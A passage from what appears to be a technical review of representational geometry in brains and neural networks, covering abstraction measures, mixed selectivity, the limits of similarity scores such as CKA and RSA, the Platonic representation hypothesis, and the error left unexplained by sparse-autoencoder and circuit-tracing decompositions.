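| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With *δ* = 0.5, a readout can solve the same-or-different problem and a decoder for *a* still transfers to new cases. The best amount of mixing depends on the noise, since both signals have to exceed it.

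### Hidden rules in monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues found this compromise in monkeys. The monkeys had to hold or release a button in response to each of four images, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. The rules for all four images changed together, without warning, every 50 to 70 trials. After experiencing the new rules with one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under those rules, so they were inferring a hidden context.

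The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Just before an image appeared, the context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas. Separability was 0.70 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Without nonlinear mixing, the eight conditions would lie at the corners of a box. A flat boundary could then make only 7 of the 35 splits perfectly, namely the three variables themselves and four majority votes among them. Bernardi and colleagues simulated boxes that generalised as well as the recorded activity. In all 100 simulations for each area, the box was less separable than the recorded activity.

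A decoder's accuracy doesn't show whether a variable is represented in an abstract format. In one prefrontal area, the representation of context changed format once the image appeared. Afterwards, a decoder could identify the context about 90% of the time, but generalisation across conditions was at chance.

The link to behaviour is weaker. On error trials, generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069 in the hippocampus and by nearly as much as generalisation in the prefrontal areas (0.063 and 0.053). Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because ordinary decoding had no significant relation to errors, but the decoding estimates were far less precise. The data therefore don't show that the monkeys' mistakes depended on the format of the context information rather than its amount.

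In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and three other brain areas in neurosurgical patients. Zeng and Wang summarise the result in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). When patients inferred the hidden context, their hippocampal neurons represented it abstractly before the stimulus appeared. While the stimulus was present, the neurons abstractly represented both the context and a grouping of the stimuli into pairs.

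The hippocampus doesn't always generalise, however. When Samborska and colleagues trained mice on problems that had the same structure but different physical layouts, prefrontal neurons generalised across the problems, while hippocampal neurons were more specific to each one. Whether a region's code looks abstract probably depends on what the experimenter changes between conditions.

### The rarity of clean categories

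If neurons only seemed to mix variables because researchers had chosen the wrong ones, they might still fall into clear groups with similar responses, whatever the right variables were. Posani, Wang and colleagues looked for such groups in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, using more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice were turning a wheel to centre an image on a screen, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Within a region, clear groups were rare outside the primary sensory areas, but groups did appear when the researchers compared neurons across the whole cortex.

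*Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, also reports that neurons rarely duplicate one another's behaviour. This makes the wrong-variables explanation less attractive, because making every neuron clean would require almost as many new labels as there are neurons. The finding is compatible with the claim that most neurons in a language model have one main meaning, because that claim concerns a different system and uses a different standard.

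Still, the mice did only one task, and a neuron that seems to mix the task's variables might respond to a single variable that nobody measured. *Frontal cortex function as derived from hierarchical predictive coding* gives an example in a model whose units learn to represent prediction errors. On a matching task, four of the six units most closely tied to performance had complicated responses to the rule, the picture and other task variables. A researcher who didn't know that the model represents errors would call these units mixed.

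The fact that mixing is common doesn't show that it was selected for a purpose. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to produce the mouse data, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organise because axons don't need precise targets. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examined a network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that only the readout learns. In simulations with 1,000 units, 99.9% of the units mixed the animal's choice with the phase of the task. But such networks are useful because random mixing gives the readout many combinations to work with, so mixing can arise by accident and still have a function.

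Counts of mixed neurons also depend on the definition. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* classified units of a trained network as mixed if they responded to both red and green, or to both directions of motion. About a third of the network's units met this definition, but each could be responding to a single variable, such as color. Only 21.6% combined a task rule with a stimulus. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues say in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that it remains unclear how best to design experiments that test for mixed selectivity.

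### From points to clouds

So far each condition has been a single point, but a category such as "dog" produces a different activity vector for every dog. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) calls this set of vectors a point-cloud manifold. A linear readout for dogs has to put the whole cloud on one side of a flat boundary.

Manifold capacity is the largest number of categories per neuron that a linear readout can typically separate into two randomly assigned groups. When each category is a single point, the capacity is 2. With *N* neurons and 2*N* points in general position, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two groups in exactly half of all possible groupings.

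Clouds lower the capacity. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018) showed that it depends mainly on a cloud's radius *R*, relative to how far its centre is from the origin, and its effective dimension *D*. If *D* is large and the clouds aren't too small,

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*

With *R* = 0.5 and *D* = 100, this gives 0.05, so 1,000 neurons can handle about 50 categories. Doubling the dimension reduces this number to 25, and doubling the radius instead reduces it to 20. For very wide clouds, the capacity approaches 1/*D*. The boundary then has to run parallel to all *D* directions of every cloud, so each category uses up about *D* of the available dimensions.

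Nonlinear mixing gives the readout more dimensions in which to separate categories, but it can also turn irrelevant differences between dogs into new directions of variation. The extra dimensions help only if the distances between clouds grow enough to compensate for this added variation.

### Language models that infer a rule

Zeng and Wang turned the hidden-context task into text. Each trial showed one of four invented words, such as "baf", and the model had to choose left or right. The correct answers for all four words reversed whenever the context changed. The model then saw the correct answer, with a reward of $25 or $5, before the next trial. They ran 30 sessions on each of eleven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

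The researchers counted a session as showing inference if responses to the second word after a switch were usually correct. In those sessions, accuracy on that word was about 80% for models and over 90% for people. These figures are similar partly because the researchers selected the sessions by accuracy on that same word. Inference was less common in models than in people, but the researchers had excluded 17 of 58 human sessions for low accuracy, which probably raised the human rate.

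While the model was processing the current word, generalisation for context was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference, and parallelism was 0.081 higher. The difference in generalisation was largest in the higher layers, at 0.155. But ordinary decoding of context rose even more in those layers, by 0.180, so the models may have inferred better because they represented the context more clearly rather than in a more abstract format. Larger models also inferred more often and had more decodable contexts, so if the comparison pools all the models, it partly compares large ones with small ones.

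Before the current word appeared, generalisation for context was about 0.90 in sessions without inference and 0.93 in sessions with it, so an abstract representation of the context is evidently not enough for inference.

Zeng and Wang's training experiments are better evidence. They trained one version of the models to predict sequences from the task, and another only to make the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel.

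| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the second word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Task sequences | 76.1% | 0.77 |
| Parallel directions | 43.2% | 0.63 |

Imposing the geometry on the lower layers improved accuracy by 0.048, which was not statistically significant. Imposing it on the higher layers improved accuracy by 0.206. This is good evidence that the training changed something the models use. But making the directions parallel requires labeling each trial with its context, and those labels could improve accuracy by themselves. A control would use the same labels to make the context easier to decode without making the directions parallel.

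Ordinary concepts show a partial version of this geometry. Hu, Niu and Varma measured how activity for about 1,000 words moved when a prompt asked about a particular aspect of each word, such as its sensory properties. They stress that each word moves in its own direction, but their figures imply that words typically moved at 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with 90 for random directions. So the prompt has a substantial effect that is shared across words, though some of it may come from the fixed wording that precedes every word.

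### The same geometry from different mechanisms

Rotating the activity can turn neurons that each encode one variable into neurons that mix several, but it doesn't change separability or cross-condition generalisation. Bayones and colleagues similarly argue that separable readouts don't require separate classes of cells. Because rotation doesn't affect the two measures, they can reveal structure that labels for single neurons miss, but they can't show which neurons or connections produce it.

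Very different systems can also develop the same geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, those two variables were abstract, but none of the other 33 splits of the digits was. Separability was 0.96. A network that learned a version of the monkeys' task by reinforcement learning also developed a geometry like the monkeys' in many training runs. Finding the geometry in the hippocampus therefore doesn't show how the hippocampus learned it, or which later neurons read it.

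Researchers could test whether mixing has a function in an artificial network by removing only its nonlinear part. They would fit each neuron's activity with a weighted sum of the task variables, then subtract whatever depends on combinations of them. In the three-neuron example, this sets *δ* to zero. If the network still used *a* and *b* correctly but could no longer compute whether they agreed, the mixing would have a function in that task. If nothing changed, and removing equally large random variation did no harm either, the mixing would probably be a by-product. To test the wrong-variables explanation, researchers would look for new variables that made the neurons' responses simple in some tasks, then check whether the same variables also did so in other tasks.

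## Do matching representations imply matching computations?

Bernardi and colleagues found similar geometries in monkeys and in small artificial networks, but the monkeys and the networks may still solve the task differently. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare a network with a brain or another network. They give both systems the same inputs and measure how similar the activity is, but they usually want to know whether the computations are similar.

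### Similarity scores

Two networks rarely have neurons that correspond one to one, and may not have the same number of neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids the need to match neurons. For each network, researchers make a table of the distances between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and they correlate the two tables. The correlation is high if, for example, both networks place cats near dogs and far from lorries.

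Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses tables of dot products instead of distances. Let *K* be the first network's table, with one row and one column per input, and *L* the second network's, after centring both so that every row and column averages zero. The linear version is

CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

It equals 1 when the two tables are proportional.

A third method, Procrustes analysis, centres both networks' sets of activation vectors, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates or reflects one set until it lies as close as possible to the other. The remaining distance is the score. Linear regression is more permissive, because it can predict each neuron's activation in one network from any weighted sum of the activations in the other.

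Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging a network's activity doesn't change any of the first three scores. Regression also gives the same result after any reversible stretching or remixing of the predicting network's axes.

A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the neurons do the same jobs. One network might have a separate neuron for each of two features, while another has a rotated version of that code in which both neurons respond to both features. All of these methods would treat the two as identical. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains more generally that the neurons' tuning determines the geometry, but differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. Differences in tuning can still affect what the network computes, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The scores also describe one layer at a time, so they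 don't depend on what later layers do with its activity.

### The same function with different activity

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which makes it easy to construct failures in both directions. Suppose each layer encodes uncorrelated properties of the inputs along perpendicular directions. If property *i* has variance *pᵢ* in the first network and *qᵢ* in the second, the formula becomes

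CKA = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* / √(Σ *pᵢ*² × Σ *qᵢ*²)

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be three such properties, each with variance 1. A neuron that carries 10*c* has variance 100.

| First layer | Second layer | First output | Second output | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | (*a*, *b*, 10*c*) | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* | 0.01 |
| (*a*, 10*c*) | (*b*, 10*c*) | *a* | *b* | 0.9999 |

In the first row, the networks compute the same function, but their representations look almost unrelated because one network also represents a property that doesn't affect its output. In the second row, the networks' representations match nearly perfectly, even though their outputs have nothing in common.

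Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden activity can vary without changing the output in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The network's output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves the output unchanged but turns the hidden activity *h* into *Qh*. The hidden layer can also carry irrelevant properties if the second layer of weights doesn't pass them on or cancels them out, so networks that solve a task perfectly can have almost any hidden activity. In one example, the researchers chose weights that let a network place items in a hierarchy while arranging the items' activation vectors in the shape of an elephant.

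They then moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions. When at least one of the two networks being compared had unconstrained hidden activity, their RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. The accuracy of linear regression depended mainly on what kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether their functions matched.

A nonlinear network's hidden activity can also change without changing its predictions. Braun, Grant and Saxe trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted classes stayed the same across the whole training set.

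These examples show what is possible, but ordinary training may never produce anything like them. The same analysis gives one reason why trained networks might be more alike. In the layer (*a*, *b*, 10*c*), the output weight on the third neuron is zero. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that weight adds a term to the output with a standard deviation of 1, as large as *a* itself. Networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights have no such irrelevant activity, and for a given dataset they all have the same table of similarities. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data has this effect. A close match between two trained networks might therefore come from a shared pressure to avoid irrelevant activity, as well as from a shared task.

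### The dominance of simple properties

The scores can mislead even when the network uses everything in the layer. Researchers therefore can't fully solve the problem by removing the directions that don't affect the output, such as those that encode the irrelevant property *c*, and comparing what remains.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several properties of each input. Properties that were simpler to compute, or that the network learned first, tended to account for more of the variance in its activity, even when it had learned all of them equally well.

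Suppose two networks share a simple property with variance 10, and each also computes a complex property with variance 1 that the other doesn't. Their CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, although half of what each network computes is different. Now suppose both networks compute the same two properties but learn them in opposite orders, so that the property with variance 10 in one network has variance 1 in the other. Their CKA is 20/101, or 0.20.

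Rescaling every property to the same variance would fix both examples, but in a real network, researchers would first need to identify the properties.

### Overlapping storage

Superposition can also make networks with the same features look different. Suppose two layers of *m* neurons store the same *n* features, with strengths *z*, as *Az* and *Bz*, where each column of *A* or *B* is a feature's direction in that layer. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, RSA and linear CKA both approach the cosine between the matrices *A*ᵀ*A* and *B*ᵀ*B*, which list how strongly the feature directions overlap in each layer. Both scores therefore depend on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

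If the feature directions in the two networks are random, the expected score is about *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the number of neurons and *n* the number of features. Two layers that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would score about 0.09. If few enough features are active at a time, sparse optimisation could still recover all of them from either layer. In simulations, a pair of networks that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly.

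Directions may not be independent across real networks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some visual neurons have very similar tuning across individuals and species. To test real networks, they fitted sparse autoencoders to pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one layer's latents predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's raw activity did.

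This fits superposition but isn't strong evidence for it. The researchers trained the latents to reconstruct both layers' activity and used twice as many latents as neurons. A flexible predictor trained for this purpose might beat plain regression even without superposition.

They also suggest that larger models may look more alike because they pack their features less tightly. If so, rising similarity scores don't necessarily mean that models increasingly represent the same things.

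### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about rising similarity is that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in a language model, then counted how many pictures in the first list had their captions in the second. This overlap was greater for more capable language models, as were scores such as CKA.

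Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of this trend comes from the size of the models. When there are few inputs, CKA is positive even for unrelated activity. For example, if both layers have a participation ratio of 100, randomly pairing 1,024 pictures and captions gives an average CKA of about 0.1, and this average rises as the activity spreads over more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

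Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and finding the highest score for each shuffle. They set a threshold *τ* that unrelated models would rarely exceed, then replaced the real score *s* with (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or with zero if *s* was below *τ*. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

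*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways: neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper connects all the inputs for each model with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. This global measure also rose with capability after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links, or the distances between shared neighbours, had to agree more closely. On this account, models' representations match in which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less in how far apart those inputs are.

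### Why the trends remain disputed

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with both revisions. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Comparing the trees is therefore mostly another way of measuring neighbour overlap.

Their objection to the correction for model size is more serious. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from whichever pair of layers has the most chance similarity, which may not be the pair that gave the real score. If that chance similarity grows quickly with model size, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend. The table gives the average correlation, in four families, between language-model size and the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers.

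| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the trend had the same sign before and after correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, especially since they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

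Even neighbour overlap is less robust than it first appeared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Without clipping, the trend in neighbour overlap for BLOOMZ at middle depth changed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00. A few outlier coordinates, like those in the residual stream, may therefore determine whether models seem to converge.

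Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of pictures. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues measured a median overlap among ten neighbours of 0.091 with 256 pictures and 0.0085 with 16,384. The ten nearest pictures are much more alike in a larger set, so matching them depends on finer distinctions.

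The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 10/255 to 10/16,383, so the measured overlap went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The agreement is real, but it is mostly about which pictures are broadly similar.

A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks treating spurious correlation as genuine representation, and that a stronger version may need to analyse representations through the tasks they serve. Better statistics can correct for chance similarity, but they can't show what the networks do with the structure they share. Two models might both place pictures of dogs together, one to name the breed and the other to predict the next frame of a video.

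### Shared concepts in language models

The similarities are larger among language models. Hu, Niu and Varma compared 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of CKA whose average is zero for unrelated activity. For most of the pairs they examined, layers at the same relative depth scored above 0.7, with a modest drop near the end. Randomly reassigning words to different prompts lowered the similarity, so the models share more than a fixed vector for each word.

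Hu, Niu and Varma also compared models by how different prompts moved each word's activation vector. They used the most capable model, Qwen2.5-32B, as a reference. Similarity to it had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only 0.31 with model size. But five of the 16 models in this comparison belong to the same family as the reference, and they can't rule out that better training data explains both the capability and the similarity.

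Their best evidence comes from a test on held-out words. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted how each would move in three other models. Each prediction was an average of the remaining words' movements in that model, with more weight on words that had moved similarly to the held-out word in Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models, these predictions were better than those made with shuffled averaging weights.

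A high CKA could come from a few properties with large variance, but this result shows that the models agree on details about particular words. However, the researchers only recorded the models' activity and didn't change it, so they don't know whether the two models use it in the same way.

### Networks that may be fractured inside

Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance can hide a badly organised network. They studied small networks that each generate one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Each hidden neuron has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could view its activity as a picture too.

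Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing which variants to keep. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. In a bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

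Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because the network encodes the same information separately in several places, and entangled, because parts of the picture that should vary independently affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits their ability to generalise and keep learning.

Comparing the pictures couldn't have revealed this, since both networks produce the same skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case as two representations that are equivalent on the observed data but differ under intervention. A high similarity score between two trained networks wouldn't rule out fractured representations either, because both networks could have them.

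The case may not extend to large models, however. A network trained to produce one image of a skull never has to produce it with the mouth open, so nothing in its training rewards a separate control for the mouth. A language model is trained on the same concepts in many different combinations, so reusing them helps it much more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because each bred network descended from a long series of networks whose pictures people had found interesting.

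Some results from large models suggest the opposite. Templeton and colleagues found multilingual latents, and Feucht and colleagues found that the same neurons add months, weekdays and hours. These models could still have fractures elsewhere. A direct test would be to train image networks by gradient descent on many skulls with different mouths and eyes, and check whether the networks develop separate controls for mouths and eyes.

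### Matched interventions

Suppose two language models both place the months on a circle and answer calendar questions correctly. Their representations of the month names would probably have a high CKA. But one might be Llama 3.1 8B, which adds ordinary numbers and converts the sum into a month, while the other might answer by rotating the circle. Patching in the sum from an addition prompt would help tell them apart, because it changes Llama's answer but should have no such effect on a model that never computes the sum.

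Researchers often won't have two such clear candidates, but they could fit a linear map from a layer of the first model to a layer of the second on one set of questions. On new questions, without refitting the map, they would change the starting month in the first model's activity, pass the change through the map, and add the result to the second model's activity. If the layers play the same role, both models should switch to the same new answer. They should repeat the test in the other direction and at later steps of the calculation, because two models can represent the starting month in the same way but use it differently.

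The map has to be simple, since a flexible one could produce a match by itself. The test should fail for random changes of the same size and for an untrained copy of either model. It should also fail at some step for a third model trained to solve the task by a different method. If that model passes at every step, the test can't distinguish the methods.

The new questions should include some on which the candidate methods would probably make different errors, such as those with large sums, which Llama sometimes converts into the wrong month. If a second model made the same mistakes on the same questions, and the mapped changes also transferred at each step, that would be good evidence that the two models do calendar arithmetic in the same way. If the mapped changes had no more effect than random ones despite a high CKA, the evidence would support only the claim that the models arrange the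 months similarly.

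## How much does a decomposition leave out?

Showing that two models add months in the same way would explain one small calculation in each. Researchers have no single figure for how much of a model such work leaves unexplained. They use three measures: the share of a layer's variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, the share of influence on the output that passes through the unexplained part, and the share of prompts for which they reach an explanation they find satisfying.

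Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with sparse latents, but 39% of the weighted influence still ran through error terms. Lindsey and colleagues then used similar tools on Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they call this their own judgement and say that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

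These figures can't be converted into one another. If a dictionary halved its unexplained variance by reconstructing a direction that later layers ignore, the other two measures wouldn't change. The September 2026 survey still lists these as the published figures and found no independent audit of replacement models comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders.

### The floor under wider dictionaries

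The residual is *h* − *ĥ*, the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. Researchers also call it dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how it shrinks as dictionaries widen. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, the fitted curve is

share of variance unexplained ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 / *n*⁰·³¹⁷

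where *n* is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. Getting within one percentage point of the floor of 18.6% would take about 47 million.

The floor is an extrapolation, and a curve that fell very slowly towards zero could look much the same over the widths measured. The floor also depends on the limit of about 60 active latents. With enough latents active at once, a dictionary can rebuild any vector, so the floor isn't a property of the model alone.

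Leo Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves needed a constant term, and suggested that activations might contain something like unstructured noise. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents cuts the error by about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations but only about 3% on random noise of the same dimension. The error from a noise-like component would therefore shrink so slowly that it would look constant at any number of latents that is practical to train.

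### What the residual might contain

Some of the residual probably consists of rare features. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. They expected the model's full set of features to be orders of magnitude larger than their dictionaries.

A decomposition may also leave out dense structure. A latent for something present on nearly every token would incur the sparsity penalty nearly every time, so leaving it out may lower the training loss.

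Curved features could also make the error fall slowly. If *n* latents cover a shape of intrinsic dimension *D*, the spacing between them shrinks as *n*^(−1/*D*) and the squared error as *n*^(−2/*D*). The error falls quickly on a circle, but on a six-dimensional shape ten times as many latents only roughly halve it. It still tends to zero, so curvature alone doesn't create a floor.

The remaining possible explanation is fitting error. The autoencoder may shrink activations, choose the wrong latents or leave many unused, even if the network's features are exactly the sparse directions the autoencoder was designed to find.

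### Predicting the error from the activity

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these causes by predicting the residual from the original activation vector with a linear map. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for French text, and the direction for French is perpendicular to everything the dictionary does represent. The missing part is then the vector's component along that direction, which a linear map can extract. If a latent has a threshold, it outputs zero when its feature is weak, and the feature's whole contribution is missing. Most of that error disappears once the feature crosses the threshold, a jump that a linear map can't reproduce.

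Across the tested dictionaries, the linear map predicted the residual with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, averaged over coordinates. Another linear fit predicted the residual's squared length with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, at a fixed sparsity, widening the dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Choosing the active latents by a step-by-step search cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but it also hardly changed the unpredictable part.

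Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, while the autoencoder introduces most of the rest. To check this, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were the model's activity and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of dense structure correlated with the noise added to the input (0.98), and their estimate of introduced error correlated with the noise added to the output (0.90). But a similar test on sums of random vectors didn't work as expected, so the separation depends on how the features are arranged. The two parts also differ only modestly, since new dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained when trained on the predictable part and 59% when trained on the unpredictable part.

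It is clearer that the residual affects the model's predictions, because adding either part of it back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly, so the errors are systematic.

### Error terms in replacement models

Explained variance doesn't measure how much of a computation the latents account for. *Circuit Tracing* studies this with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input to one layer's MLP and help predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which replaces the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions, from a local replacement model, which also adds back the prediction errors to preserve the original outputs.

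The local version matches the original model on its prompt by construction, and would do so even if the latents predicted nothing. The researchers therefore measure how much of the influence avoids the error terms. The replacement score does this for whole paths from the input words to the output, and the completeness score for single steps. The survey gives these results for two kinds of transcoder with the same total number of latents:

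| | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The first score seems to have improved so much more than the second mainly because the paths became shorter. In a rough calculation, if 78% of the influence avoids the error terms at each step, the share that avoids them for 3.7 steps is 0.78³·⁷, or about 0.40. Shortening the path to 2.3 steps raises this share to 0.56, and also improving each step to 80% raises it only to 0.60.

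Shorter paths are an improvement if the omitted steps carried a feature forward unchanged. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which cross-layer latents replaced a chain of seven steps. But if the model computes something in several steps, a replacement that goes straight to the result could score better while describing the computation less accurately. Neither score covers how the model computes its attention patterns, because the replacement keeps the original patterns fixed.

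An Anthropic update from May 2026 tested whether these connections help predict the effects of steering. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five latents that activated on similar text, and asked a language model which latent in a group would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 from the activating text alone and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream latents. Adding the words each latent most directly promotes brought the score to 0.355. The connections improved the predictions, but even the best score was closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

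### Chess boards and crowded directions

Researchers can measure omissions more directly when they know some of what a network represents. A chess network trained on lists of moves has to track the board to predict legal moves, so board properties are a good partial list of what a dictionary should capture. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, which is how well individual latents identified these properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, against 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries fitted to an untrained network.

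Often no single latent matched a property, but several together did better, and the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. How much a decomposition leaves out therefore depends on whether the researcher needs one latent for each property or can recover the property from a group of latents.

Scores can be misleading even when the board is known. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the dictionaries still reconstructed it with a score of 0.52. When the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. A low score can also result from the network representing a concept poorly, rather than from a flaw in the dictionary. This may be the case for 6 of 15 concepts from chess strategy, for which the probes also fell short of the researchers' standard.

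In synthetic data, all the true directions are known. On such data, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. This is less surprising given how crowded that many directions are in 100 dimensions. Among 3,200 *random* directions, the one closest to a given vector typically accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Removing that component and repeating the search twenty times would explain roughly 90% of the squared length, even though none of the directions need be related to the true ones.

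A sparse autoencoder doesn't search this way, so the 90% isn't a prediction of its performance. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same problem in encoders that do search step by step. On synthetic data, these encoders reconstructed the activity well by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, but recovered the features poorly.

### Donkey Kong on a known chip

The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They had the same full access to the chip that researchers have to an artificial network, but engineers already knew how the chip worked.

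Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still run three video games. Nearly half of these lesions stopped all three games, nearly half had no visible effect, and the few others stopped only some of the games. A researcher might call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it is part of a general circuit, such as one for arithmetic. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, but they could infer little from this about what those transistors did. They found plenty of structure in the data but could not work out from it how the chip's circuits combine to process information.

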